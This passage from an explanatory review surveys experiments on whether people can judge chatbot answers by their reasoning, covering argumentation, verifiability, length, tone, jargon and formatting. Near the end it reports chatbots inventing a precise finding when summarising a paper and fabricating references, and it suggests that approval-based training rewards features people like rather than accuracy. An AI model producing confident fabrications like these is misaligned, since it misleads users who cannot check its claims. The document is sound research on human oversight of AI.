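1. If Linda is married, she is a married person looking at Patrick, who is unmarried.
2. If Linda is unmarried, Paul is a married person looking at her.
3. Linda must be one or the other, so the answer is yes either way.

A reader can check this argument in seconds, even one who would never have thought to consider the two cases separately. None of its statements is esoteric in Goldman's sense.

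In one experiment, 166 people gave the usual wrong answer and 19 gave the right one for the right reason. Each person then read an earlier participant's argument against their answer. Of those who had been wrong, 65 (39%) switched to the right answer, and 62 of them could then justify it correctly. None of the 19 switched to the wrong answer. People who were very sure of their wrong answer changed their minds about as often as those who were less sure.

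Trouche and colleagues also checked whether the argument was persuasive merely because of its wording. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" the right answer. Participants read the same arguments, but the one for "yes" was no longer valid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed their mind.

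Discussion helped even more than a single written argument. Among Swiss students, 22% solved the original puzzle alone, and 63% answered correctly after discussing it in groups of three to five. Every group analysed that had a member who had solved the puzzle adopted that member's answer, even when someone else was more confident. Trouche and colleagues excluded one group that had such a member but still answered incorrectly, because its members had argued that widowers might count as neither married nor unmarried.

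In six studies with another standard logic problem, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people underestimate how much discussion helps, and that specialists do too (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

### Arguments, majorities and authority

People might also accept a right answer because others believe it or an authority endorses it. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) reports experiments designed to separate these influences, using the same puzzle. One experiment also used a problem about the price of a bat and a ball.

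In one study, 226 students worked in 12 groups of about 19. Students in half of the groups discussed the problems with their neighbours, while those in the other half could only show one another their answers. Discussion spread the right answers quickly, even in a group where only three of 24 students had started with the right one. Students who only saw one another's answers improved no faster than students who worked alone.

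In an online experiment, Claidière and colleagues told people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had given the right answer, "yes", to the puzzle about Linda. Nobody who had answered "cannot be determined" changed their mind. When other participants also read an argument for each answer, about half of those who had been wrong switched to "yes".

Complete arguments were also more persuasive than incomplete ones. A complete argument persuaded 49.6% of people who had given the usual wrong answer, while an incomplete one, such as just stating that Linda's marital status made no difference, persuaded 22.2%. Of the 26 people convinced by an incomplete argument, 18 then wrote a complete one, so they must have worked out the missing steps themselves.

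Authority had a larger effect than the majority. When the experimenters told people the right answer without an argument, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when they added the argument. Claidière and colleagues conclude that authority does little to spread such beliefs, because few people who accept an answer on authority can explain it to anyone else. Only seven of the 22 people who accepted the bare answer gave a complete argument for it, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also seen the argument.

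For a single reader, though, authority seems to matter a lot. The argument persuaded 78% of people when it came from the experimenters, but only about 50% in a separate experiment when it came from another participant. Many users probably treat a chatbot as at least a partial authority, so they may accept its arguments because of both the reasoning and the source.

These experiments provide strong evidence that people can recognise a good argument for an answer they failed to find. They provide much less evidence about bad arguments, because the people who resisted an argument for the wrong answer had already found the right one. The altered version of the puzzle comes closest to testing people without special insight, but most people's first guess on it happened to be right. None of the experiments tested how often people with no idea of the answer would accept a plausible argument for a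 wrong one, which is the usual danger for someone relying on a chatbot.

### What makes an answer demonstrable

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin explained why right answers often win in group discussion. He called an answer demonstrable if someone who has it can show the others that it is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, list the four conditions that he set out with John Adamopoulos:

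1. The group agrees on a system of words or mathematics to work in, such as the rules of algebra.
2. The group has enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a right solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Laughlin thought of demonstrability as a matter of degree, with mathematical puzzles at one end and questions of taste or judgement at the other.

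The Linda puzzle meets all four conditions. A question about the coiled extension reel may fail the third, even when the chatbot gives the right answer. The chatbot could correctly explain that the loops trap one another's heat, but someone who has never learned this would have to take it on trust.

Trouche and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which the third condition probably failed. Thirteen-year-olds gave more wrong answers to a physics problem after discussing it. To solve it, they had to distinguish ordinary speed from the speed of rotation, a distinction they had probably never learned. The children with the wrong answer may well have had the more sensible arguments, given what the group knew.

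People do not always recognise good reasoning, even when it uses familiar concepts. Trouche and colleagues gave ten-year-olds a sum about a stamp collector's purchases and sales. Thirteen groups included a child who had solved it, but only eight of those groups adopted the right answer. The most confident child often won the argument instead.

A conversation with a chatbot differs from a group discussion on the fourth condition. When the chatbot is wrong and the user doesn't know the answer, neither can demonstrate the right one. In one of the groups that Claidière and colleagues studied, nobody had the right answer before or after the discussion. Three of the Swiss groups did find the answer even though no member had started with it. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* suggests that discussion helps when people share a goal and disagree. A non-expert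 with no opinion of their own gives the chatbot little to argue against.

### Verbal and visual puzzles

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence here that an AI's own explanations can help people judge its answers. They gave 80 people ten difficult multiple-choice LSAT questions along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were correct. Participants earned 10 shekels for each question they answered correctly.

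One group of 20 saw only the AI's answers. A second also saw its explanations, and a third saw explanations that people had written for the study by Bansal and colleagues. A fourth saw the probability the AI gave each option.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Questions answered correctly | Agreed with AI when it was right | Chose the right answer when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
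| AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Human-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The AI's explanations raised people's accuracy by 24 points. About two thirds of this gain came from people accepting more of the AI's right answers, which could have happened through persuasion alone. But people also corrected the AI's mistakes more often, when persuasion alone should have led them to correct fewer. People who saw the explanations were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time.

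The table's last column, which Cohen and colleagues call recovery, does not give the false acceptance rate, because each question had four options and someone could reject the AI's wrong answer but choose another wrong one. The gain in recovery is also less certain than the gain in accuracy because it comes from just four questions. Its 95% interval runs from about 5 to 35 points if every judgement was independent. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference in recovery between the groups, but the test result they print is identical to the one for accuracy, so they may have copied it by mistake.

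The study had no group that answered the LSAT questions without help, so it cannot show how much people gained over working alone. In a pilot by Bansal and colleagues, people without AI help answered 67% of a set of 20 LSAT questions correctly. If the ten questions in the newer study were about as hard, its 72.5% would be only a modest improvement.

One reason for the good result may be that the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option. When its choice was wrong, readers could compare it with a comment on the right option. The human-written explanations contained only arguments for the AI's choice, so readers had less help noticing that another option was better.

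Explanations did not help in the same way with visual puzzles. In a separate study, Cohen and colleagues asked 27 people to choose the missing panel in a three-by-three grid of shapes. Participants answered first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally after seeing an explanation, either in words or as a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after the AI's answer and 48.8% after the explanation. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 at the same stages, so explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

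In a second visual study, with 20 people in each group, participants corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a written explanation and 37.5% when they saw probabilities. This gap is weaker evidence that explanations hide errors than its size suggests. In one version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues call the differences in correction rates significant, but again print the same test result as for accuracy. In another version, the differences across the groups fall just short of significance (p = .055).

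The two groups also saw answers from different AI models, and the researchers chose a separate set of puzzles for each group so that each model would be right on six out of ten. Some of the gap may therefore come from the puzzles rather than the explanations.

Very different comparison groups may explain why the result on the LSAT questions was encouraging, while summaries of the AI's reasoning did not help people solve similar problems in the larger experiment by Fernandes and colleagues. Participants in the larger experiment could ask the chatbot questions, so even those who saw no summary could ask for an explanation. In the smaller LSAT study, people without an explanation saw only the AI's choice of option. The larger experiment therefore tested whether summaries add anything to a conversation, and the smaller one tested whether comments on the options are better than a bare answer.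 The comments may well be better, but with only 20 people in each group, the 24-point gain could easily be an overestimate.

### The cost of checking

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They are interested in cases where a person and an AI together do better than either alone, which requires the person to catch some of the AI's mistakes without rejecting too many of its right answers.

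The main example is a maze. Deciding whether a large maze has a route to the exit can take a long time, but if the AI draws a route, anyone can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. If the route crosses a wall, the explanation has failed, but there may be another route, and the reader has to solve the maze themselves to find out.

An AI may explain that it rejected a loan application because of the applicant's income. Even if this is exactly how it reached its decision, the explanation does not let anyone check whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, whether people can verify an explanation matters more than whether it faithfully describes how the AI decided.

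Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested how much the effort of checking matters. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. In most of the studies, the AI was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a route that passed through a wall.

Without explanations, people accepted more wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Highlighting the AI's route reduced this overreliance only on the largest mazes, where solving the maze without help took the most effort. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were much harder to follow, and people who saw them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation.

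The researchers then made the AI's mistakes even easier to see by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. In another study, people relied less on wrong answers when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, and an explanation helps when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem. If this is right, readers who don't check a chatbot's answer may have decided that checking isn't worth the trouble, and aren't necessarily gullible.

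### Does verifiability explain the mixed results?

The idea of verifiability would explain little if researchers could call an explanation verifiable whenever it helped. Fok and Weld support their rule with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five cases, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

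The pattern is impressive, but Fok and Weld made these judgements after the results were known. The table includes two studies of questions about long texts. They marked the fixed arguments in one study as unverifiable, and people there did not do better than both alternatives. They marked the interactive explanations in the other as verifiable, and people there did do better than both. Asking questions may make an answer easier to check, but we cannot tell from the table whether the results influenced the labels.

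They also marked the LSAT explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study as unverifiable. The later LSAT result is therefore a problem for the rule, unless the new explanations were easier to check. A prediction Fok and Weld made in 2023 gives some independent reason to think they were. They expected that drawing a route to one exit would not help people much in deciding which of three exits had the shortest route, but that drawing the shortest routes to all three would. An LSAT question likewise asks for the best of several options, and ChatGPT-5 had commented on all of them. The later result fits the prediction, although the AI's explanations also differed from the human-written ones in other ways.

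The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers changed how easy the explanations were to check and then measured what people did. The results may also explain why written explanations failed on the visual puzzles. People had everything they needed to check the answer on the screen, but they had to match a description in words to a grid of shapes, much as they had to match written directions to a maze. Cohen and colleagues similarly propose that explanations work best when they take the same form as the problem.

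The account probably needs refining. *Graphionale* (2026) compared written explanations with diagrams of the same kind of reasoning. On visual problems, the diagrams made people worse at matching their trust to the AI's accuracy. A diagram of an argument doesn't show the puzzle itself, so a visual format alone may not make checking easier.

Being able to check the reasoning also isn't enough by itself. Readers often seem to miss contradictions they could easily check, such as the one about Brazil's population, unless someone asks them to look for errors.

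The effort of checking can explain this, but not every failure. A larger reward might persuade more people to compare the two population figures. It would not help someone judge the claim about the coiled cable from the explanation alone if they knew nothing about how cables lose heat.

Researchers could test the rule more fairly by measuring verifiability in advance. One group of non-experts could try to check a set of explanations while researchers recorded their speed and success rate. A second group would then use the same explanations to decide whether to accept an AI's answers. If verifiability explains the mixed results, the explanations that the first group checked quickly and accurately should most help the second group tell correct answers from incorrect ones, even if other explanations are more persuasive.

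## Which surface features make reasoning look better than it is?

Readers who cannot check an explanation, or who decide it isn't worth the effort, may judge it by surface cues such as length, tone or vocabulary. Researchers test whether a cue misleads people by varying it separately from the quality of the reasoning and seeing whether judgements change.

### Length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 Americans how likely it was that a language model's answers were correct. Each person saw 40 questions with the model's answers. Some saw multiple-choice questions in subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o.

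Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence with the language model's own, which is based on the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Chatbots don't normally display these probabilities. The researchers used one measure of calibration and one of discrimination.

The first measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence. If people are 90% confident on average about the answers in one band, but only 60% of those answers are right, the error for that band is 0.30. The overall error is the average across bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the model's.

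The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The discrimination gap is the difference between the model's AUC and people's.

| Source of the confidence rating | Calibration error (GPT-3.5 / PaLM 2 / GPT-4o) | AUC (GPT-3.5 / PaLM 2 / GPT-4o) |
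|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities | 0.10 / 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.75 / 0.78 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.26 / 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.59 / 0.60 / 0.59 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.15 / 0.23 / 0.11 | 0.69 / 0.65 / 0.69 |

With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.59). Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3, similar to the values in the exam-problem experiment. The model's own probabilities correspond to a d′ of about 1, so they contained useful information about its accuracy that its explanations did not convey.

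The calibration gap may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o got only 63% of the trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set they came from. Someone who expected GPT-4o to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident. The low AUC is harder to explain this way, because AUC doesn't depend on the share of answers that are right.

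To test the effect of length, the researchers gave 179 of the participants three kinds of explanation. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. The third kind was a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare statements, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the long explanations didn't seem to help them judge the answers. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the statistical test moderately favoured no difference between the two.

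By contrast, people in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment agreed with the AI equally often whether they saw one line of reasoning or three. Both results can be true, because Chen and colleagues counted decisions, and people can become slightly more confident without changing their decision.

### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. People were most confident in an answer when its explanation included "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident with "I am not sure". This fits the results on tone from Sun and colleagues and from Park and colleagues.

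The hesitant versions often differed in their arguments as well as their wording, because the researchers had asked the models to explain why they were unsure. In one, GPT-3.5 expressed doubt about a correct answer to a physics question and then endorsed a wrong one. In a further experiment, the models rewrote their original explanations to sound more or less certain, and the pattern of results was the same.

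Confident wording can also affect people whose job is to find mistakes. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that the assertiveness of a model's response biased raters' judgements of how many factual errors it contained.

Sensitivity to tone would be useful if a chatbot sounded confident only when it was likely to be right. To estimate the benefit, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for probabilities up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. As the last row of the table shows, people's calibration and discrimination both improved.

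These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers ran a simulation on existing ratings and chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. But the average AUC across all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

Better judgements of the AI did not lead to better answers. People also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve people's accuracy, because those who doubted an answer usually had no better one. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the answer or asked someone.

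### Technical vocabulary

In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested whether irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more convincing. They asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, such as the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know. The good explanation for the curse of knowledge was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one only restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

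*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. It also cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly significant effect among laypeople.

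Väth and colleagues repeated the test online with 430 people, ranging from those without a high-school diploma to professors of neuroscience. The irrelevant sentence raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise. All groups preferred good explanations to bad ones, but not by much. The bad explanations explained nothing, yet their average rating was 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.89 for the good ones.

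The effect also varies with the example. In an annual classroom exercise, 887 biology and biochemistry students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 but hardly changed the rating of the bad one.

Researchers have ruled out extra length and brain images as the reasons irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations more appealing. Väth and colleagues cite several studies showing that length is not responsible. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, ran four experiments with 385 students and found that irrelevant neuroscience increased the appeal of explanations, but adding a brain image did not increase it further. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience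 explanations* (2015) notes that other researchers had also found the effect without using pictures.

Neuroscience is not the only science with this appeal. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor investigated how far it extends in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. In a 2016 article, the same researchers reported that, in several fields, people preferred explanations with irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological. They called this a "reductive allure", because explaining something by its smaller parts seems to get closer to the real cause.

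Irrelevant mathematics can also make research look better. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Kimmo Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge research from two abstracts. He had added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper to one of them. People tended to rate that abstract more highly, although those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine did not.

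### When jargon helps and when it backfires

Other researchers have found that jargon puts readers off. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) tried to reconcile these findings in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, which reports nine experiments with 6,698 participants. They varied how complete the explanations were and whether jargon was added to the plain text or replaced some of it.

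One topic was why some candy gives off sparks when crushed. The circular explanation was "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." The version with added jargon mentioned colliding charged leptons and electromagnetic waves. A complete explanation described each step, from the static electricity that crushing produces to the release of light. The table gives the change in average ratings compared with the plain version.

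| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing text | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. In more complete explanations, adding jargon made no clear difference to satisfaction, and replacing plain words with jargon reduced it. Content mattered more than vocabulary. Without jargon, circular explanations scored about 2.8 for satisfaction and more complete ones about 4.4. Adding jargon to a circular explanation made up less than half of that difference.

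Cruz and Lombrozo think that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the jargon fills it. Someone who reads that scented candles cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair mechanisms" may assume that these mechanisms are the missing link. Participants did report fewer gaps in circular explanations when they contained jargon, even when the technical terms were invented words such as "dryholysis", which couldn't have taught them anything.

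The researchers also found that the perceived gaps statistically accounted for some or all of the effect on satisfaction. But people who already like an explanation may report fewer gaps in it, which weakens this evidence. A rival account is that jargon makes the author seem more expert. But it did so for both circular and complete explanations, so perceived expertise alone can't explain why only the circular ones became more satisfying.

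Readers usually notice when jargon keeps them from understanding a statement (Goldman calls such statements "semantically esoteric"), but these experiments show that noticing this doesn't necessarily make them less satisfied.

Chatbots usually give fuller explanations than "candy gives off light because it is crushed", so jargon may not make most of their answers much more appealing. Jargon is most dangerous when it replaces a step in the reasoning. If the answer about the extension reel had claimed that coiling leaves the cable's "steady-state ampacity" unchanged, a reader might have mistaken the term for a reason.

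### Fluent prose

Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports a study by the university's communication scientists in which users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. This suggests that good style can make up for bad content. Accuracy still seems to have mattered, because users who responded only to style should have preferred the eloquent system.

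A conversational manner can also make a chatbot's answers seem more trustworthy. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was what the researchers called "ridiculously wrong". Liao and Sundar think conversation weakens people's usual belief that machines lack intuition and human judgement. Giving people tools to verify the information made them more sceptical.

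### Reasons without content

Sometimes any reason seems to work better than none. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask people waiting at a photocopier to let them go first. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if no reason was given. If the person added "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, about as many as when the person claimed to be in a rush (94%). Psychologists call an empty reason like needing to make copies "placebic", after "placebo".

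The effect disappeared when the request was larger. When the request was for 20 pages, 24% of people agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, compared with 42% who heard the real one. This suggests that people pay more attention to a reason when more is at stake. The experiment also measured whether people would do a small favour, which is different from whether they would believe an answer.

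*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites research in which people preferred explanations that included an empty label for the thing being explained. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, people were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers without one. But those explanations had content, so the result doesn't show that an empty one would have raised confidence as much.

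### Formatting

Much of the evidence on formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see responses from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to rank the chatbots. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), site researchers Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang estimated how much style affected the votes by adding four features to the statistical model behind the ranking: differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages.

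Length had a much larger effect than any of the three formatting features. When the researchers adjusted for style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. This suggests that presentation had raised some models' rankings.

The votes can't show how much of this was a mistake. Response length wasn't randomly assigned, and a longer response may be better because it covers more of the question. People may also sensibly prefer headings because they make a response easier to use. Adjusting for style could therefore remove some real differences in quality. Voters could also pick the better of two responses without believing either was correct, so these results are weaker evidence about false acceptance than the experiments on length and tone.

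### Why a weak explanation can feel satisfying

One possible mechanism is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Psychologists have found that people tend to treat this ease as a sign that a statement is true or that its author is competent. This could explain the appeal of eloquent chatbots, and it fits the finding that people liked complete explanations less when jargon replaced plain words. Daniel Oppenheimer (2006) found that readers judged authors who used needlessly long words to be less intelligent.

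Fluency can't be the only feature that makes reasoning look better than it is, because jargon made circular explanations more satisfying without making them easier to understand. People seem to have assumed that an explanation existed somewhere and mistaken that for having received one.

This resembles the illusion of explanatory depth, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. They asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. They had probably confused knowing what a device does, or being able to see its parts, with knowing how it works.

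Cruz and Lombrozo used the same technique on jargon. In one experiment, 512 people rated two circular explanations, one with jargon and one without, then tried to explain each phenomenon themselves. Afterwards, they were less satisfied with the explanation with jargon, and its advantage over the plain one fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Answering a follow-up question also reduced the effect of jargon, but neither exercise removed it completely.

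People also became less confident that they could explain the phenomenon well. The researchers analysed explanations from 374 participants, and only 22% of those written after reading jargon contained any jargon. Most people had felt they could explain the phenomenon, apparently in part because of the jargon, but they then explained it without using those terms.

Trying to explain a claim probably reveals missing steps better than false ones. Someone who tries to explain how candles cause cancer soon finds they can't say what happens in between. Someone who tries to explain why the coiled cable is safe can repeat that coiling changes neither the current nor the resistance. That argument seems complete, so trying to explain it may not reveal that anything is wrong.

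In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people can't investigate everything, so they need a way to decide when to stop. They usually rely on a feeling of clarity. When an idea seems to make sense of things, they conclude that they have thought about it enough and move on.

Nguyen argues that others can exploit this habit by making an idea feel clearer than it is. A conspiracy theory, for example, may seem to connect many puzzling events at once. This feeling of clarity is especially dangerous because it stops people from making the enquiries that could show the idea is false. He compares the feeling's appeal to the taste for sugar and fat, which helped people find nourishing food until manufacturers learned to exploit it.

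People asked fewer follow-up questions in the Theta experiment, which fits this account. But the study did not measure a feeling of clarity, and people may stop asking because an explanation has answered their question. Stopping is a mistake only if people do it too readily when the answer is wrong.

### Is it irrational to rely on surface cues?

Experts can usually say more about a subject than non-experts, and they know its technical terms, so a non-expert may be reasonable to trust the more detailed of two advisers. The experiments don't refute this, because the researchers deliberately broke the usual link between these cues and the quality of the reasoning. Participants may have relied on a habit that works well in everyday life.

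Cruz and Lombrozo accept part of this defence. They argue that people can use jargon as a placeholder for knowledge that others in their community have. In some of their experiments, jargon also made people more willing to defer to experts, which is often sensible for someone who can't judge the science themselves.

A cue is evidence that an answer is right only if it occurs more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Suppose half of all human advisers know the answer to some question, and 80% of those who know it give a detailed explanation, compared with 30% of those who don't. Someone who hears a detailed explanation can then be about 73% confident that the adviser knows the answer (80 ÷ (80 + 30)).

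Now suppose a chatbot is also right half the time, but gives a detailed explanation with 98% of its right answers and 96% of its wrong ones. Detail raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only about 50.5%. A lack of detail is more informative, since only a third of the answers without it are right, but those answers make up just 3% of the total.

The percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a difference of this kind. People who don't know a subject find it hard to invent consistent details, and they risk embarrassment if someone checks. A language model can easily produce details for any answer. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits that answer, which would make it sound assertive even when it is wrong. Training on human approval may make this worse by rewarding features people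 like.

Precise figures and references used to be fairly good signs that someone had done research. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops. The summary included the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27%, although the study had nothing to do with memory. He noticed only because he knew the paper, and he points out that such a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked.

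References can mislead in the same way. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked chatbots for lists of ten scientific references on health questions. The median completeness score was 40%, and none of the chatbots produced a fully accurate list in 25 attempts. Some of the listed papers did not exist. A neat list of references is therefore weak evidence for a chatbot's answer until someone has opened the references.

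Magnus argues more generally in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new problem for the strategies people use to decide whether to believe familiar sources. Readers can't solve it just by becoming more suspicious of long or polished answers. If right and wrong answers are equally polished, polish doesn't help readers tell them apart.

Surface cues can still be useful. If weak models write less coherently than strong ones, readers can learn something about a chatbot's general competence from the quality of its writing, though little about whether a particular answer is right. A cue can also remain informative if developers keep it correlated with accuracy, as in the simulation where wording matched the models' confidence.

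Details are also useful when readers can check them. An invented reference may look as convincing as a real one, but a reader who searches for it can find out whether the paper exists and whether it supports the claim. Illingworth now asks for the original source every time, and says checking it takes about two minutes.

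## Which cues do people say they use?

Researchers tested length, tone and jargon by changing each cue and measuring its effect. Others have asked people what they pay attention to. Before the Theta experiment, Kim and colleagues had 16 people think aloud while they answered questions with ChatGPT. Each person got one general knowledge question, one about health or law, and one in mathematics, and none knew the answers beforehand. They could send as many messages as they liked and open any links ChatGPT gave, but couldn't search the web themselves.

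Explanations, inconsistencies and sources stood out in what people said. One participant said that the more ChatGPT explained, the more they could rely on it. Others became suspicious when an answer was inconsistent, such as one in which Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo but both had hosted twice. One person accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board, then opened a source and realised that the calculation used the wrong board size.

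These cues are sensible, but they often didn't keep people from accepting wrong answers. When ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, participants still ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases. Their average confidence in those cases was 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with a right answer. In a second round, the researchers suggested follow-up requests. Confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases, but people changed their answer in only three. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, which is weak evidence because a model can repeat a mistake.

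### Cues in health, programming and everyday use

*Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 people aged 21 to 78 to imagine having a health problem, such as migraines, and to think aloud while consulting a chatbot. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 12 programmers who had compared answers from an early version of ChatGPT with human answers from the programming site Stack Overflow. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models sometimes produce.

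The table groups the reported cues by what each one tracks. The figures for Kim and colleagues come from written comments after the Theta experiment.

| What the cue tracks | Reported cue | Study | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Logical flaws, or reasoning that makes no sense | Kabir and colleagues | 10 of 12 |
| Content | Poor quality of content | Ryser and colleagues | 58% of those who had noticed a hallucination |
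| Content | First lines restate the question correctly | Ramesh and colleagues | 6 of 15 |
| Content | Explanation contradicts itself | Kim and colleagues | 19 of 308 |
| Presentation | Bold headings or highlighted phrases | Ramesh and colleagues | 5 of 15 |
| Presentation | Closing summary | Ramesh and colleagues | 4 of 15 |
| Provenance | Answer matches a familiar website | Ramesh and colleagues | 5 of 15 |
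| Provenance | Answer conflicts with its own sources | Kim and colleagues | 45 of 308 |
| Provenance | No sources given | Kim and colleagues | 29 of 308 |
| Gut feeling | Intuition or common sense | Ryser and colleagues | 5% |

These shares aren't comparable between studies, because the researchers asked different questions. People may also use a cue that they don't think to mention.

Several of the content cues give little indication of whether a particular answer is right. Some participants in the health study first asked trial questions, such as what migraines are, and checked the replies against what they already knew. This tests the chatbot's general competence. A chatbot that restates a question correctly has probably picked up the right details, but it may still answer wrongly.

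The programmers came closest to judging the reasoning itself. Their main way of catching errors was to read the answers for logical flaws, which most of them did, and all of them tested some of the code. They still missed 39% of the wrong answers. When asked why, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its thorough, readable solutions had made them believe it.

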